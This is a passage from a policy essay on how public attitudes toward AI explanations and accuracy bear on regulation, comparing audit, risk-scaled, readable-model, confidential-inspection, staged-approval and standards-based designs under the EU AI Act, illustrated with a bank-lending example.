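Jurors thought a correct diagnosis could save a stroke patient's life, and that these patients rarely ask how doctors reached it. One juror compared a successful kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". The comparison works less well for patients who don't get a kidney, and some jurors wanted those patients to learn how they could improve their chances.

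In the other two cases, jurors thought people could act on an explanation. A rejected applicant could improve her skills, and an offender could work on whatever had counted against him. Jurors also worried more about biased data in these cases, and thought an explanation would help people find and challenge the bias. They doubted that a job always has one best candidate, so they had less reason to value a system said to find that candidate more often.

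High stakes alone don't explain when people prefer accuracy, since a decision about an offender can affect the rest of his life. It seems to matter more whether a correct answer exists and whether the person can act on the reasons. With a loan, the borrower either repays or doesn't, which favours accuracy, but a refused applicant can reduce her card balance and apply again, which favours an explanation. The juries didn't consider lending, so this is only a guess at how they would have voted.

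Thirty-six jurors are also a small sample, and the two juries disagreed about hiring. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a stroke charity worker and a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from people a system had rejected.

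Doctors may want explanations more than their patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. Unlike patients, doctors often have to justify a decision afterwards, which gives them an extra reason to want an explanation.

### Explanations can increase trust in wrong answers

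People don't always act on a preference for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a system that recommended jokes when its workings seemed opaque to them, even though they knew it predicted people's taste better than humans did. The stakes were low, so the result may not apply to uses such as medical scans. But it suggests that an explanation can persuade people to use a system they would otherwise reject.

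Getting people to accept an AI system's recommendation is useful only if the recommendation is right. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for tasks such as answering law-school admission questions. The assistant was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined results of person and assistant.

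Readable models don't necessarily solve the problem. In experiments published the same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to consider.

Experts have the same difficulty. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research, who worked on the apartment study, says in Kainos' *From explainability to understandability and prospect to procedure* that explanations can cause even data scientists to "overtrust" models. She argues for "appropriate trust", meaning that people rely on a model only as far as its performance justifies. A regulator who judged explanations by how much customers trusted them could end up rewarding the most persuasive ones instead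 of the most accurate.

### Does using AI mean accepting it?

More than a billion people use AI systems whose workings nobody fully understands. This is fairly strong evidence that most of them don't insist on an explanation before using AI, at least for a chatbot. Some of this use is clearly voluntary. In DSIT's *Public Engagement Survey* (2026), an official UK survey, 83% of the online respondents who used generative AI had used it in their personal lives, and 54% for work. People may have less choice at work, because an employer can require them to use it.

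Many people who use AI still want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 Americans in June and July and found that 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who didn't use AI. People can use AI regularly and still want it regulated, just as people who drive every day want brakes to be inspected.

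Use is much weaker evidence when somebody else makes the decision with AI. The woman in the lending example chose to apply for a loan, but not to have a neural network assess her. She may not have known about it, since only 24% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had heard of AI tools that estimate whether someone will repay a loan. Only 18% had heard of tools that assess welfare claims, and people who need welfare usually can't switch to a provider with a more transparent system. In the Melbourne study, the most popular of the eight measures was a right to opt out, which suggests that people want a choice they often don't have.

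### Withholding a useful product

Nobody has established how people would react if an audit rule kept a product they valued off the market. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But 79% also considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and they didn't have to say which mattered more. Slower development is also abstract, which makes it easier for people to accept than losing a chatbot they use every day.

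An event in June 2026 came somewhat closer to a real test. According to an October article in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Verasight conducted its survey between those dates and included a question apparently about this dispute. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe, 56% of respondents said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

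Most people may not have used the withdrawn models, so their indifference doesn't predict how they would react if a popular free chatbot disappeared. They might also react differently if a hospital had to stop using a system that detected strokes better than its doctors. 86% of the jurors would have chosen such a system even without an explanation. Researchers could learn more by giving people a real choice, for instance between an audited assistant and a more capable unaudited one, and recording which they still used after a month.

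## How can rules be written so that neural networks can meet them?

Lawmakers can write rules that neural networks can meet by requiring things their developers can produce, such as records, test results and access for inspectors. Each kind of rule has a drawback, often for the person who wanted reasons for a decision, and some kinds can't be applied together to the same decision.

In early 2019 Loi, in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, made the incompatibility claim about the draft guidelines themselves. Loi wrote this comment with several co-authors for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, and a Swiss research task force. If every AI system had to be traceable and auditable, they warned, most current AI development could be "a dead end", and businesses and public bodies were unlikely to accept the demand. They asked the expert group how it would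 deal with this. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed at least six answers:

| Design | What the bank would have to do | Could it keep its neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| Records and audits in place of reasons | Log each decision and let an outsider audit the results | Yes |
| Duties scaled to the stakes | Meet strict duties for lending and light ones for most chatbot answers | Yes |
| Readable models for listed decisions | Use a model that people can read, if lending is on the list | Only if the law has an exception |
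| Confidential access | Open its data, and if necessary its code, to an inspector | Yes |
| Approval that widens with evidence | Start with a loan officer deciding every case | Yes, in stages |
| Technical standards | Follow a published method | Depends on the standard |

### Records and audits in place of reasons

Under this design, a developer who can't give reasons for an output may offer records and an independent audit instead. The expert group's final text allowed roughly this. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, quotes a similar 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. They wanted a trusted third party to examine automated decisions because such a body could protect people even "when explanations are infeasible or too complex for lay comprehension".

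The refused woman would get her log entry and a summary of the latest audit, which might report that the network treats men and women with the same repayment history alike. She could correct a wrong entry but couldn't dispute how the network weighed her figures, and good average results across thousands of applicants wouldn't show that it had judged her correctly. *Comments on the “Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI”*, from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, urged the expert group to discuss mandatory "contestability" as well as transparency. It raised this in connection with situations where one side has much more power than the other, as a bank has over an applicant.

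Defenders of the design could reply that a person can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The law could entitle her to a new decision by a loan officer who hasn't seen the score. These reviews would also produce evidence about the network. If officers reversed 200 of 1,000 contested refusals, an auditor would have good reason to examine how the network treats similar applicants. But the officers could also be wrong, and applicants who contest refusals may not be typical.

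This design can't be the only rule for automated lending in the EU, because the Dun & Bradstreet ruling already entitles the woman to an explanation. It suits uses where nobody has a right to an explanation, such as a network that sorts a bank's incoming mail.

### Duties that rise with the stakes

Rules can also be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. Aviation's levels A to E work this way, and so does much of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

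The Act treats the two differently because a general-purpose model has no single use to grade. The same language model can write a birthday message or advise someone to take out a €300,000 mortgage. If lawmakers graded it by its most dangerous use, it would be heavily regulated even when writing birthday messages, but if they graded it by its most common use, that regulation wouldn't cover the mortgage advice.

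The Act therefore requires the model's developer to document the model, while a company that puts it to a high-risk use takes on the duties for that use. The bank's lending network would be high-risk, but a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would not. If the bank let the chatbot assess whether customers could repay a loan, the stricter duties would apply to the chatbot too.

This division works only if the bank can get enough information from the model's developer. Grading models by capability also requires a way to measure capability. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but a small model distilled from a larger one may have many of the same abilities and still fall below the limit.

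Söderlund also points out that most AI systems are in the lowest category, which has no minimum transparency duties. An inspector who suspects one of them of manipulating its users, which the Act prohibits, may therefore find no records to examine. Lawmakers could require every commercial system to keep a basic log. For a system like the bank's network, storing the log would cost very little.

### Readable models for a short list of decisions

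Some scholars would prohibit black boxes for certain decisions. Rudin proposed this where a readable model performs equally well, as it often does on loan data. Söderlund cites two scholars with similar views about the public sector. Madalina Busuioc writes that for high-stakes decisions about individuals, "algorithms can neither be secret (proprietary) nor uninterpretable". Paul de Laat would also accept a model whose outputs people can understand after the event. This weaker condition might allow a neural network with good explanation tools.

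If lawmakers put lending on the list, the woman could read the rule that led to her refusal and check it by hand. But people would disagree about what belongs on the list. The English citizens' juries wanted the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes but preferred explanations for decisions about offenders, although a mistake in either case can ruin a life. A readable model might also make more mistakes, and the borrowers who default because of those mistakes are harder to identify than the applicants who get a clear letter.

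Lawmakers could deal with the second problem by allowing an exception for networks that are clearly more accurate. The bank would train a network and a readable model on 80,000 of its old applications and test both on the other 20,000. Suppose each model approved 15,000 of these, and 600 of the borrowers approved by the network had defaulted, compared with 630 of those approved by the readable model. Chance could produce such a small difference, so the bank would have to use the readable model. If the numbers were 600 and 900, the network would clearly be more accurate. Lawmakers would have to decide beforehand how many avoidable defaults to accept in exchange for a readable model, since no test can determine that number.

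A vague rule can have the same effect as a list, even if nobody intended it. Söderlund cites Martin Ebers and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that a duty to fully understand a system's capacities and limitations wasn't feasible for some AI and could become an "indirect ban of opaque high-risk AI systems". The final Act requires the people overseeing a system to "properly understand" its "relevant" capacities and limitations. That is easier to meet, but a regulator must still decide what counts as proper understanding.

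### Inspectors who may see what the public may not

Companies often refuse to disclose how a system works because competitors could copy it or customers could manipulate it. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency" as a solution. Expert bodies would see everything relevant and have a legal duty to keep it secret. Söderlund argues that the AI Act largely adopts this idea, although it gives different bodies different access. In the version adopted in 2024, the main ones were:

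| Body | What it may see or do |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | See the documentation and the data for training and testing, inspect premises unannounced and, as a last resort, read the source code |
| Notified body, an organisation accredited to certify products | See largely the same documentation, run its own tests and examine relevant parameters, but not read the source code |
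| Authority that protects fundamental rights | See the documentation of high-risk systems in the listed uses and, if it isn't enough, ask for further tests |
| AI Office | See the documentation of general-purpose models and ask for any further information it needs |

The Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies read the source code too. Söderlund thinks lawmakers removed this because companies doubted the notified bodies could keep secrets. But for a neural network, the "relevant parameters" presumably include the weights, which would help a notified body more than the code that runs them.

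The Act requires companies to show certain information to authorities, but not to give up their trade secrets in general. EU trade secrets law already allows such disclosure in the public interest. In the bank's case, an inspector could examine the 100,000 applications and the test results without a rival seeing either. The woman wouldn't see them, but she could complain to someone with access to them.

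The authorities may not have enough staff to use these powers. If a country had 3,000 high-risk systems and ten inspectors who could each examine 15 a year, each system would get an inspection about once every 20 years. Söderlund sees the underfunded authorities that enforce the GDPR as a worrying precedent, and cites Michael Veale and Frederik Borgesius, who called the estimated budget for enforcing the AI Act "dangerously optimistic". Because most providers of systems for the listed uses assess their own systems before launch, an inspector would often arrive only after something had gone wrong. Periodic outside audits are possible, as notified bodies must audit the makers of some medical devices at least once a year.

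National authorities can call on experts from a scientific panel the Act created. Banks are also easier to oversee than most, because the Act generally makes existing financial supervisors responsible for them, and these supervisors already review banks' models. They may still lack people who understand neural networks.

The public would also have to trust inspections it can't see. One of Söderlund's examples is the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation into whether Google favoured its own services in search results. The agency closed the case with a short statement and didn't publish the details behind its decision. In Pasquale's account, political appointees may have overruled a recommendation to sue. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over similar allegations. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing how many systems it inspected, what it found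 and why it closed a case, all without revealing a company's code.

An inspector with access to the bank's weights can run more tests than the woman can, but may still not understand the system. Söderlund doubts whether current explanation tools are reliable enough for deciding whether a system complies with the law.

### Approval that widens with the evidence

Utah's acne pilot lets physicians check fewer prescriptions as the AI system builds up a record. Lawmakers could loosen oversight in similar stages elsewhere. Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and Gianclaudio Malgieri and Pasquale have argued that high-risk systems should need a licence before use. Neither proposal necessarily involves stages, but an agency that grants licences can also limit them and later extend them.

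The bank might begin by having a loan officer decide every case while the network only advises. After 1,000 decisions, the network could approve loans alone while an officer reviewed each refusal. Later the officer might check only a sample. If defaults rose above an agreed level, the bank would automatically return to the previous stage.

Lending is harder to supervise this way than acne treatment because the evidence takes years to arrive and covers only the people the bank accepted. To learn about the others, the bank could lend to 200 randomly chosen applicants who score just above the limit, with an average score of 0.12. If the scores are accurate, about 24 of them will default. If only eight do, the network almost certainly overestimates the risk for people like the refused woman. But a default could harm the borrowers as well as the bank, so the loans would have to be small and the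 regulator would have to consent.

Regulators must also decide when a retrained system has to go back to the first stage. Loi asked in 2019 whether changing a single item of training data makes an AI system a different one, and what then happens to the trust people have placed in it. A rule like the FDA's advance approval of planned changes would let the bank retrain its network every year without starting again, as long as the new version passed the agreed test.

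A longer record still doesn't rule out rare disasters, and a system's first users take more risk than later ones. Staged approval therefore works best where early mistakes are reversible and regulators can detect them quickly.

### Leaving the detail to technical standards

Lawmakers rarely know enough to specify how a company should test a network. In the EU they usually write general requirements and leave the details to standards bodies. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, explains the incentive to follow these standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system developed according to it complies. Companies may choose another method but must then show that it is good enough.

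A standard could, for example, require that the number of defaults the bank predicts stay within a set margin of the actual number. The woman would still not learn why the bank refused her, but the bank would know what it had to achieve, and an inspector could check whether it had.

In the Lawfare article *EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, Pouget (2023) argued that nobody yet knew how to write adequate standards for neural networks in high-risk uses. EU standards have to be "objectively verifiable", so they need tests, but engineers often don't know what to test for. A network that seems to recognise an object may have learned to recognise the object's usual background instead. Researchers didn't discover that networks relied on imperceptible patterns in pixels until somebody thought to check. Users made ChatGPT produce potentially dangerous content within hours,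 although its developers had tested it to prevent this.

Pouget expected one of three outcomes. The standards might be so weak that dangerous systems passed. They might be so vague or unfinished that authorities had to decide case by case. Or the EU might accept that some networks couldn't meet the law's requirements and keep them out of high-risk uses until people understood them better. Pouget thought the third might be right. Pouget also considered standards for documentation, record-keeping and monitoring "invaluable", but warned that they could create false confidence if nobody could test the system itself.

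The argument is stronger for chatbots, which accept any text, than for the bank's lending network. The bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, so a standard can set a measurable limit on the network's errors. International bodies have since published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks and on ways to explain models. These standards offer methods, but a lawmaker or regulator may still have to decide how robust a particular system must be.

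### The European standards in late 2026

The first European standard written for the AI Act concerns the company more than its model. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. Its listing in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company can therefore follow it even if no one understands its network.

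The standards that concern the systems themselves were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg:

| Subject | What it could settle for the bank |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Which harms it must look for, and how |
| Logging | What each entry must record |
| Transparency | What a loan officer must be able to find out about a score |
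| Human oversight | How the officer can check and overrule the network |
| Bias | How to measure unequal treatment of applicants |
| Quality of datasets | Whether the 100,000 old applications are good enough |
| Cybersecurity | Which attacks the network must withstand |

The draft on logging went out for comment in May, at the same time as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It links its general requirements to levels of traceability and requires companies to keep reassessing which events to log. It also has separate sections on events that could reveal a dangerous situation or a substantial change to the system. None of its section headings concerns the reasons for an output, which belong more to the transparency standard. Söderlund expects the standards bodies to play a decisive role in defining how transparent a system must be, and therefore which systems are too opaque.

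The delay has several causes. Smith notes that the committee is unusually large and diverse, and that the EU wants standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". This supports part of Pouget's argument. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including skipping the final vote on a draft that had done well in public comment. The law firm CMS reported that some drafters expected this to seriously harm the work and critics saw a threat to consensus. The remaining standards were due by the end of 2026.

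DIGITALEUROPE wants 12 months of preparation, which would have to start on 2 December 2026 for the duties that begin on 2 December 2027. The European edition of the international logging standard will come out half a year too late for that. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a post on a constitutional law blog, that the EU's 2026 amendment gave more time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place.

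Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out which organisations the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials were registered to follow the committee's work, but that they didn't draft the standards or vote. The department responsible had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission said its own staff would check the finished standards before it listed them.

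The European Ombudsman's case record (2026) shows that the inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because lawmakers who leave the detail to standards also leave some political choices to the people who draft them, such as how much an applicant or loan officer should be able to learn about a score.

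### Do audits reward paperwork?

A company can satisfy an auditor with good documents and still have an unsafe product. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors often check an organisation's own system of controls because the work itself is hard to judge, and how the organisation then concentrates on looking auditable.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, checked the company's documents and quality system on announced visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. EU medical device rules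 adopted that year require unannounced audits.

Audits can work much better when the auditor has a reason to be accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment that changed this for some factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

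Government inspections can also make workplaces safer. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with similar ones that it hadn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims afterwards.

These results suggest that the objection is right about audits in which the company chooses the auditor and the auditor only examines documents. The Illinois law also lets the company choose. A better rule for the bank would have a regulator assign the auditor, who would draw refusals from the log without notice, rerun them and compare the results with real defaults. The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect, because everyone there agreed on how to measure smoke. AI auditors still lack common measures, so repeating an audit may not show which auditor was right.

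Loi's comment calls accountability "pointless" if nobody has the information, skills, motivation and time to check AI systems. Most people have to rely on a more sceptical minority to do this for them. But even experts may fail to predict an unfair result from a system and its training data, particularly with neural networks, so Loi wanted the people affected to learn what to look out for. Regulators could support this by making it easy to complain and having auditors investigate clusters of complaints. If forty people who had recently moved complained about refusals, an auditor would know to check how the system treats people who have recently moved.

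CISPA, whose comments don't mention traceability or auditability, criticised the draft as a whole. It worried that voluntary recommendations gave companies no incentive to act, and that the principles were vague enough for designers to interpret as they liked. Some of the recommendations were already binding law, for example under the GDPR. CISPA considered the draft's checklist a useful first step, but wanted the security questions to cover what abilities an attacker might have, and then whether the system could withstand such an attacker, rather than whether the developer had considered particular attacks. A system can be vulnerable to a new attack even if its developer has considered the known ones.

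### Which designs can be combined

Most of the designs need good records, because inspectors need something to examine and staged approval requires results for each version of the system. Scaling duties to the stakes also combines easily with the other designs, because it determines how much each system must record and who must check it. Standards can supply the measurements for all of them.

A law can't, however, allow records in place of reasons and also require a readable model for the same decision. It could apply each rule to different uses. The bank might use a readable model for refusing loans and a neural network, with records and audits, for detecting fraud. Lawmakers would still have to decide which rule applied to each decision.

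Staged approval conflicts with a standard that sets one pass mark before launch, since a new system can't yet have the record that the last stage requires. A standard could set a separate mark for each stage instead. Staged approval would be harder to combine with a system that learns continuously, because evidence about last month's version might not apply to today's.

Loi pointed out that keeping track of all the data can conflict with privacy, trade secrets and protection against manipulation. Confidential access helps with the last two because competitors and fraudsters don't see the records. It helps much less with privacy because the bank still has to store the woman's income and debts for the inspector. It can also conflict with her right to contest the decision if only the inspector may see the evidence she needs. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an authority or court then decides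 what to pass on to her.

For the bank in the EU, a workable combination would be a log of every decision, a tested what-if statement for each refusal, access for the financial supervisor and a gradual start. The bank could keep its network, and the woman would learn what might get her a loan next time. She still wouldn't see the whole rule the network applied to her. If lawmakers think she should, they have to put lending on the list of decisions that require a readable model.
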